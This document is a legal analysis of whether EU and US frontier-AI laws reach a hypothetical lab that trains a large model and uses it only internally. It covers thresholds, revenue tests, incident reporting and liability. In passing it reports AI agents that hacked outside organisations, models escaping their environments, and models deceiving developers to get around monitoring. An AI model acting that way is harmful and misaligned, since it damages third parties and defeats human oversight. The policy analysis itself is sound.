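The most direct obstacle to coverage is the definition of a general-purpose AI model, because its exception for research, development and prototyping is in an article rather than a recital. In a commentary published by Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying reads this definition together with those of "provider" and "placing on the market", and concludes that all the Chapter V duties, from technical documentation to incident reports, presuppose a model on the market. Zhang attributes the gap to lawmakers who had a finished, static model in mind.

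The word "before" is ambiguous when a company never sells its model. Read literally, it makes the model permanently exempt, because the period before market placement never ends. But the exception may only be meant for work that leads up to a release. Recital 97 also limits the exception to models used solely for research, development and prototyping, and it is a stretch to call a model a prototype if a whole company has relied on it every day for a year.

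Article 2(8) has a similar limit. It exempts work done before a company puts a system into service, and on Pistillo's view in-house use is itself putting into service. The exemption would then cover training and early tests but end when staff start to use the model for real work. How much of the earlier work it covers is also unsettled. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, treats all training as exempt, while Pistillo's full text leaves open whether all of it is.

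A lab that uses its model only for AI research has a better argument under Article 2(6), because it can say that AI research is scientific research. Pistillo answers that recital 25 distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research, and uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to interpret the distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means controlled work with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production and developing a substance further. By analogy, training a small model to study one kind of failure would be scientific, while looking for a training method that makes the next model more capable would be product-oriented.

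The analogy with chemicals regulation gives usable examples but is not very strong, as Pistillo partly concedes. Scientific research can be large in scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider. The recitals of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, describe scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and a court might find AI regulation more similar to data protection law than to chemicals law. The purpose of research does not always settle the question either, because a method that someone discovers out of curiosity can end up in the next commercial model.

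The best argument against coverage is recital 97's exception for internal processes, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The exception begins with "in any case", which suggests that it overrides the recital's sentence about building a model into a system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support this reading. They list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, but only under the recital's conditions, so use for purely internal processes is not covered. Pistillo cites the example without the conditions.

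Even this argument is open to doubt, because an exception for some internal uses implies that other internal uses count. The exception's conditions are also vague. An unreleased model that writes code for ChatGPT may or may not be "essential" for providing ChatGPT. A model that sorts job applications clearly affects people's rights. A model that breaks into a stranger's servers may also affect them, for example by copying personal data, but the company would then learn that it had duties only after the harm they were meant to prevent.

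The text best supports a reading between the two positions, in which a company that uses its own model in the EU places it on the market unless the use is purely internal in the recital's sense. This reading gives both sentences of the recital a purpose and agrees with the guidelines. It also makes a company with customers more likely to be covered than one without. Anthropic's in-house models help it make products that it sells in Europe, while a lab with no products can argue that none of its in-house work is essential to providing one.

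### Notice of a training run

Article 52 seems to apply to a developer much earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10^25 FLOP condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Recital 112 explains that notice can be due this early because developers have to plan large training runs and reserve the computing power, so they know before training ends that they will pass the threshold. Lab Q would have known when it reserved its chips. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a provider may argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but it still has to notify the Commission.

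However, the duty falls on "the relevant provider", and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. Read literally, this means a start-up training its first model would not have to give notice until launch day. The words about knowing in advance would then have no effect for a first model, and recital 112 would make little sense. A court would probably avoid that result by treating a developer as already a provider if it intends to release its model in the EU. This would fit the Commission's guidelines. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports that they treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run and including all later development and use.

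Even this more generous reading doesn't cover Lab Q, because Lab Q does not intend to release anything. Pistillo separates the two issues in a footnote. Duties can apply during the training of a model that is headed for the market, but that doesn't mean they apply to a model that isn't. Lab Q would owe a notice only if its in-house use already counted as market placement, which returns to the dispute over recital 97. If the company decided in 2028 to release the model in Europe, the duty would apply then, perhaps years after the training run.

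A company that already sells models in Europe faces more legal risk. If its in-house model comes from the same pre-training run as one of its products, the Commission could argue that both are part of a single model's lifecycle and that the Act's duties cover both. A research model with its own training run has no such link to a product.

The Commission can also classify a model as presenting systemic risk without waiting for a notice, but only if it learns that the model exists and the model meets the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. Zhang expects regulators to develop a category of "quasi-provider", which the present Act lacks, with duties that begin during training and testing.

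### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they meet their Chapter V duties. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and much of it concerns the period before release.

Signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They carry out lighter evaluations at points set in advance, such as a given amount of training compute, and continue to develop or use the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also promise to protect the weights throughout, and to track and report serious incidents. The risks they have to consider include a model's ability to automate AI research. These measures would deal with most of the dangers of in-house use if Lab Q followed them.

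Other promises depend on when a model goes on the market. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before that date, and must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, at about the same time. The report describes how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and how it intends to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months. This is what a regulator would most want to know about automated AI research, but neither the full assessment nor the report comes due if the model stays in-house.

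The Code cannot extend the Act's scope. It helps companies comply with the Act, so a company the Act doesn't cover can ignore it. Lab Q could sign voluntarily, but the Commission could not treat a broken promise as a breach of the Act, because the Act would not apply to Lab Q.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines took effect a year later, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models (even before release), restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers are directed at providers, so they do not help the Commission with a company that has never come under Chapter V.

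The maximum fine also suits companies with sales. For a provider of general-purpose models it is

maximum fine = the larger of 3% × worldwide annual turnover and €15 million.

For companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could have to pay 600 million. Lab Q has no turnover, so the most it could have to pay is 15 million euros, or roughly 1 percent of its annual research spending. An order to take a model off the market would have no effect on a company with no model on the market.

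The Commission first used its powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), the safety questions were about how companies prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use once a model is public. More than thirty other companies received questions only about copyright. (Zhang's commentary includes the thirty among the recipients of the systemic-risk requests, which looks like a confusion of the two groups.)

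By October the questions had moved closer to in-house work. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the security topic included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office considered the documents insufficient. Lawyers objected that the research exclusion puts such tests beyond the Act.

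On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exclusion.

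That theory is easier to apply to OpenAI than to a company like Lab Q. OpenAI already sells models in Europe, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, was already a product. The Commission could build a case on that model alone, without deciding whether the Act covers the internal research model that did most of the damage. If it decided that the Act covers the research model too, it would adopt something close to Pistillo's position, and OpenAI would have good reason to challenge the decision in court.

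Incident reports have raised the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable but says future ones may not be. Part of the problem is that the definition of a serious incident includes deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious harm to property, and a theft of private code doesn't clearly fit any of these. OpenAI did not file a formal report when it discovered a further security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact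 with the company. It would have had no such contact with a lab that had never entered the European market.

### Lab Q in California and in Paris

Lab Q trained its model with twenty times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. This matters only if the Act applies, which depends partly on where the lab's staff are located.

| Question | Offices only in California | With a research office in Paris |
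|---|---|---|
| Does Lab Q put an AI system into service in the Union? | No | Probably, once Paris staff use the model |
| Is it a deployer located in the Union? | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Does its model count as placed on the market? | No | Disputed, but probably not |
| Must it notify the Commission under Article 52? | No | Only if the model counts as placed on the market |
| Maximum fine under the rules for models | None | 15 million euros if those rules apply |

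Lab Q has offices only in California and has no European users, customers or staff. The Commission cannot rely on Pistillo's argument here, because the definition of putting into service requires own use in the Union. The rule about output used in the Union would apply if Lab Q sent its model's results to someone in Europe who used them, but Lab Q does not share them. Even that rule concerns systems, and does not by itself impose the duties on models. If one of Lab Q's agents broke into a company in Lyon, French criminal law and data protection law might apply. But the AI Act would not have required Lab Q to test the model beforehand, and the victim could hardly be said to have "used" the agent's output.

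Suppose twenty researchers in Lab Q's Paris office log in to the model in California and have it run experiments. Lab Q is then using its own system in the Union, although it is still unclear how much European use the Act requires. The model is part of that system, so under recital 97 it would count as placed on the market. The Commission could demand a notice under Article 52, a risk assessment, adequate security and reports of serious incidents.

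Lab Q would have two defences. First, it could say that the system's sole purpose is scientific research. Pistillo would reply that work towards a more capable model is product-oriented, and that 50,000 chips are far beyond laboratory scale. This is plausible, but Lab Q has never had a product and can say that it doesn't plan one, so it is about the hardest case for distinguishing scientific research from product-oriented research.

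The exception for internal processes is Lab Q's stronger defence. Only its own staff use the model, and the work is not essential to any product or service because Lab Q has none. The Commission would have to show that the work affects the rights of natural persons. It might point to personal data in the experiments or to the danger that an agent gets out, but the risk of a future break-in is weak evidence that rights are affected now. The Paris version of Lab Q would therefore probably escape the duties on models too, though this is much less certain than for the Californian version. Selling even one service that depended on the model would weaken this defence considerably.

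Lab Q could also remove most of the doubt by denying its Paris staff access to the model and its results, or by opening the office outside the EU. Safe Superintelligence has no office in the EU, so it is already in the same position as the Californian Lab Q.

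## Do American laws cover a developer with no customers and no revenue?

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. All three state laws define the developers they cover by the computing power used in training, and none requires a sale. California's law therefore covers Lab Q, although the EU's AI Act does not. However, Lab Q has only the lighter duties, because the duties written for in-house use apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and Lab Q has no revenue.

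### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much computing power. Lab Q therefore became a frontier developer on the first day of its training run, about 58 days before the run passed the threshold.

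SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access does not count if its main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was probably a deployment, since the partners used Claude Mythos Preview on their own software, but giving a model to METR for testing would not be. Lab Q has not given outsiders either kind of access, so it has not deployed a model.

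The definition of catastrophic risk is wider. It covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
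- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Storing weights that a terrorist group might steal or running agents in-house can be a catastrophic risk in this sense, so the legislators evidently had unreleased models in mind. The gap for Lab Q exists because some duties apply to every frontier developer and others only to large ones.

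| Duty in SB 53 | Who owes it | Does Lab Q owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| Allow safety staff to report dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| Publish a short transparency report when deploying a model | Every frontier developer | Only if it deploys one |
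| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | No |
| Send the state internal-use risk summaries | Large frontier developers | No |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large frontier developers | No |

### What Lab Q has to do in California

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers must state in their reports whether the incident involved internal use, so Lab Q could not argue that accidents with an unreleased model are exempt.

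But very few incidents qualify. Theft of the weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied Lab Q's weights tomorrow, Lab Q would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the definition sets the threshold at 50 people or a billion dollars. An incident can qualify without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

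The Hugging Face intrusion shows how high this threshold is. Nobody was injured and nothing suggests damage near a billion dollars, so OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion only if its agents' behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI itself. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page introducing a bill to amend SB 53, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met the threshold. It also says that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reporting.

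SB 53 also sets no fine for Lab Q if it fails to report. Its civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation apply to "a large frontier developer", and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The Attorney General might instead try suing Lab Q under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break other laws, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. A court could well reject such a suit, since the Legislature chose to penalise only large developers.

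The ban on misleading statements has little effect on a company that stays silent about risk, as Lab Q is free to do. Lab Q would break the ban if it told investors in bad faith that its model could not possibly help with a cyberattack.

Lab Q's most useful duty is to protect whistleblowers. It may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the employee from doing so. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections apply even if the company has never released a product or earned revenue.

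However, only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. In a lab of 80 people, that might be three or four, or nobody if the lab has given no one that task. Other staff have only California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. An engineer at Lab Q without those duties would have much weaker protection for reporting something dangerous but legal, and more of what Lab Q does is legal because SB 53 requires so little of it.

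### The revenue test

Large frontier developers have to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, comply with it, and review it every year. Three of its ten required topics deal directly with models that no outsider can use:

- how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff
- how it reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
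- how it manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting round oversight.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. They are the only regular source from which California could learn about a model's dangers before its release.

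These provisions respond quite directly to the concerns that METR and Apollo Research raised in early 2025. A company owes them only if it meets this test:

its own revenue + its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year > 500 million dollars.

Lab Q has no gross revenue. The 6 billion dollars it has raised is capital, not revenue, because investors received shares for it. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", so the Attorney General might argue that interest on the money counts. At 4 percent, an unspent 6 billion dollars would earn 240 million a year, less than half the 500 million dollar threshold. Even 12 billion dollars, the higher total for Safe Superintelligence's funding, would earn 480 million, which is still below the threshold.

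The revenue of a developer's affiliates also counts toward the threshold. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner, whether directly or through intermediaries. A research subsidiary of Google would therefore be a large developer from the day it started training, even if it never had any revenue of its own. If the founder of Lab Q also controlled a supermarket chain, the supermarkets' revenue would count. But an investor without control is not an affiliate. Nvidia's revenue is far above the threshold, but nothing reported about its investment in Safe Superintelligence suggests that Nvidia controls the company. SB 53 does not define "control", so it could be harder to decide whether a large investor with several board seats or a veto over major decisions is an affiliate.

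The test therefore has odd results for secretive developers. A trading firm with 2 billion dollars of revenue that trained a frontier model purely for its own use would have to publish a framework and send in summaries, but Lab Q, which spends 1.5 billion a year on AI research and does nothing else, would not. Even if Lab Q started selling a product and earned 3 billion dollars from it in 2028, it would not become a large developer until 2029.

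The Legislature chose revenue largely to spare start-ups. In its findings, it wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 describes the bill as light-touch and much narrower than its predecessor. To meet opposition, supporters raised the revenue threshold and dropped an audit requirement before the bill passed. Revenue is also a fairly convenient measure, since companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes.

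Large, wealthy companies usually have high revenue, but a lab that has decided not to sell can be large and wealthy without it. The bill's author described its targets as "well-resourced" companies, according to a Senate analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The statute requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a large developer so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A company with billions in the bank and 50,000 chips is well-resourced by any ordinary standard, so the department has a good reason to recommend a change, though only the Legislature can amend the definition.

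In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Two other states have already copied the law's revenue test.

### New York dropped a test that Lab Q would have met

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally looked at spending. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it treated a company as a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than 100 million dollars in total on computing power to train such models. Lab Q's single run used 50,000 chips for about 2,800 hours. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, it cost

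50,000 × 2,800 × 2 dollars ≈ 280 million dollars.

Lab Q would have passed the test almost three times over without a customer.

In 2026 New York replaced this test with California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act covers large developers whose revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the preceding year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms the switch and adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a company 1 million dollars, and each later one 3 million. The new test removes the main duties for a lab without sales, but it is a modest change for most companies, since anyone who sells a frontier model successfully will meet either test.

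The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer, but as Davis Polk explains, the most onerous duties and their civil enforcement apply only to large developers. New York also requires large developers to register with the state, which Lab Q would not have to do.

New York's law does have one advantage for regulating unreleased models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, says the law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so development alone is enough. Lab Q's offices are all in California, but if its cloud company ran the training on chips in Buffalo, New York could argue that Lab Q had developed its model there. SB 53 has no comparable clause about location. That omission makes no difference to Lab Q, but a lab in Texas with no staff, chips or users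 in California would have good grounds to deny that California could regulate it.

### Illinois added audits and kept the revenue test

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It was the third such state law and the first to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

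The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework. According to Wilson Sonsini, the company must provide everything reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. Such an audit could be valuable for in-house models because the auditor would see records that customers and journalists never see. At OpenAI, an auditor might have found the missed warnings of May and June 2026, if they were relevant to the framework.

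Lab Q would not be subject to the audit. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Illinois also defines a large developer by annual revenue of 500 million dollars, including affiliates' revenue. As in the other states, a developer becomes a frontier developer by training above a compute threshold, so neither Illinois nor California requires a release. Illinois requires incident reports sooner, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

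| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a company a frontier developer | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Training above a compute threshold |
| What makes it a large one | Revenue above 500 million dollars | Revenue above 500 million dollars | Revenue above 500 million dollars |
| Exempts universities doing academic research | No | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Large developers, from 2028 |
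| Maximum civil penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |
| Would Lab Q be a large developer? | No | No | No |

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the three laws provision by provision, describes the exemption. The exemption would matter if a New York university trained a frontier model for its own research.

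California's SB 53 does not define what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company. A large developer could argue that a trial by twenty engineers is not extensive, and nobody has established where the line is. The New York and Illinois laws follow California's closely enough that they probably leave similar room for argument. This ambiguity does not affect Lab Q, which would owe no framework even if all 80 of its staff used the model constantly, because it has no revenue.

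*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws and defends their general approach. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for asking companies to publish a framework instead of telling them exactly how to test, but it doesn't support the revenue test. Fast change is just as much a reason to want information from a lab that sells nothing, and probably more so, because only the lab can provide it.

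### SB 1047 and the ASSURE Act

In 2024, California's Legislature passed a bill that would have covered Lab Q from the beginning. SB 1047 applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power, and it would have required their developers to set up safety governance before they started training, according to a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly. The final text of the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, also required an assessment before the developer used a model for anything beyond training and evaluation. Lab Q's use of its model for AI research would very likely have counted as such a use, though the company might have replied that the research was itself the training of the next model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which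 he said could give the public a false sense of security.

A new bill would cover Lab Q again. On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan, who had criticised SB 53's incident threshold, introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1. It would amend SB 53 to define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than 100 million dollars a year on frontier AI research and development. Lab Q, which spends fifteen times that, would have to assess its models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, let state-assigned evaluators work inside the company, and report incidents within 24 hours. The bill would also expand the definition of a reportable incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026.

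In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the bill as SB 53 with real enforcement. He says it would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk in itself, which would cover exactly what Lab Q does with its model. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects that its technical problems will need fixing. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring both this bill and SB 27, a stricter one that would limit how much computing power developers put into AI research. Both bills are only days old, and SB 53's history shows how much a threshold can change before a bill becomes law.

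### Federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would set up a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 FLOP for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Starting a training run is enough, so a company could count as a developer before it releases anything. But the bill defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody, which excludes purely internal use.

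Every developer would have to take part in the programme and provide information on request, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. No one could deploy a system without first complying. The duty to take part would therefore cover an unreleased model, but the ban on deployment would not. Lab Q would have to let the department examine its model or face fines of at least $1 million a day, but it could keep using the model in-house whatever the tests found.

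Lab Q might object that a model for its own staff is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Federal courts usually interpret that phrase broadly, and a company that rents chips from a national cloud provider to build something worth billions would struggle to persuade them of this. Because the bill has no revenue test, it would do more to regulate a lab like Lab Q than any other proposal in Congress whose terms are clear.

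A draft bill circulated in the House in June 2026, and H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Restrepo (2026) says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the act could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. It is uncertain whether either bill would cover an unreleased model. To cover Lab Q, a bill would need duties that begin with training or in-house use, without a revenue test like California's.

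Another draft, written by Anthropic, became public in October after circulating among congressional staff. It classes models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft and warned that this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His worry has some basis, because many start-ups could pay the roughly 14 million dollars that 10^25 FLOP costs at the rent assumed for Lab Q.

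Lab Q's model is twenty times that threshold, so it would count as a frontier model. Lab Q might still have no duties under the draft, because even a low compute threshold has no effect on an unreleased model if the duties begin only at launch. The public dispute has been about which companies the draft would include. If Congress does not pass the Senate bill and H.R. 9925 by early January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

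### Computer-crime law and negligence

General law applies to Lab Q even if it sells nothing. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, and an employee who told the model to do so would be as guilty as one who used any other tool. People worry most about an agent breaking into a company by itself while working on a research task. That would be harder to prosecute, because prosecutors would need a human who acted intentionally or knowingly, and there might not be one. Staff who had seen the agent do this before and let it continue would have a much weaker defense.

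Victims can also sue under that Act if they lose at least $5,000. But the Act bars civil claims for negligent software design, and Lab Q would certainly argue that an agent's unplanned break-in falls under this exclusion.

The more natural claim is negligence under state law. The victim would have to prove that Lab Q did not take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. SB 53 may help the victim even if the developer has few duties under it. The law leaves other law in force, and the Legislature says in its findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". The incidents of 2026 also help the victim, because a lab that runs agents with internet access can no longer claim that a break-in was unforeseeable.

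In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue in negligence for purely financial losses. A company whose servers Lab Q's agents had damaged would therefore have a stronger claim than one that had only paid experts to investigate. Strict product liability, which doesn't require a victim to prove carelessness, wouldn't help because it applies to those who supply products. A court could remove the need to prove carelessness by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts do with blasting. That would be a major step, because judges ask whether reasonable care could make the activity safe, and AI developers would say that it can.

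Lab Q has billions of dollars to lose, so the prospect of paying damages gives it some reason to be careful. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victim has to know whom to sue. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents did not know until the company told them. A company's assets also would not cover the worst harms. General law gives regulators no routine access to a developer's tests.

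### The suit to stop frontier development

One current lawsuit tries to use general law before harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

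The groups object to development itself, so their theory does not depend on a release. If they won, a court could conceivably issue a similar order against Lab Q, but they are unlikely to win. The court would have to decide that building a lawful technology is unfair to the public because of what it may do later, and judges may well say that such a decision belongs to legislators. The companies can also point to SB 53, in which California considered the dangers of frontier models and chose to regulate their development without forbidding it.

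Lab Q would be harder to sue than the five defendants. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Customers of OpenAI or Google can at least cite what they paid, but Lab Q has no customers. Advocacy groups could rely on a different kind of loss, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to counter an unfair practice. They would first have to know enough about Lab Q to have spent time on it. The Attorney General doesn't need to show any loss, so a public lawsuit would be easier to start, but the state would still have to prove that a company it has never inspected is doing something unfair.

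## Could rules start from the computing power used in training?

A duty triggered by training compute can reach a developer without customers, because every frontier model has to be trained, even if it is never sold. California already uses training compute to define a frontier developer, but its revenue test leaves Lab Q with light duties. A 2023 federal order went further and applied to large training runs regardless of the company's revenue or release plans. Training compute is a good way for a regulator to learn that a large model is coming. It works less well for a lab that has found a way to train with less compute, and regulators would be slow to notice such a discovery at a lab that publishes nothing.

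### Counting the operations in a training run

Researchers usually write the rule of thumb for training compute, C, as

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of active parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count toward N. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 500 billion of them on each token, N is 500 billion.

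Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token, it performs about two operations for each active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If Lab Q's model has 500 billion active parameters and its training data came to 67 trillion tokens, then

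C = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (6.7 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Lab Q would have known both numbers before it started. The formula leaves out some computation, mainly for processing very long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

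Chips run below their peak speed during training because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve. At 40 percent utilisation, Lab Q's 50,000 chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100, need the 116 days calculated earlier.

Erben and colleagues put normal utilisation between 20 and 60 percent. At 20 percent the run would take 231 days, and at 60 percent 77 days. A regulator who knew just the number of chips could therefore predict only very roughly when training would end.

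The two methods use different records, so a company that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify both consistently. Across 23 models with enough published detail, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when the thresholds in use are a factor of ten apart. Lab Q's model would still be above 10^26 FLOP if its estimate were 40 percent too high.

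Large runs also need hardware that is hard to hide. Meta used 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI had 100,000 in one place by July 2024. But the amount of hardware needed depends on the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips. With Lab Q's speed and utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about 141 days to pass 10^25 FLOP and almost four years to pass 10^26.

### What a regulator could learn, and when

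A developer becomes more certain about a training run as its start gets closer. Erben and colleagues divide this process into six stages. The last column shows their timings applied to Lab Q's 116-day run.

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer can report | Days until Lab Q's model is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough size of the model, most compute available | About 200 to 480 |
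| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Approximate parameters and data | About 150 to 210 |
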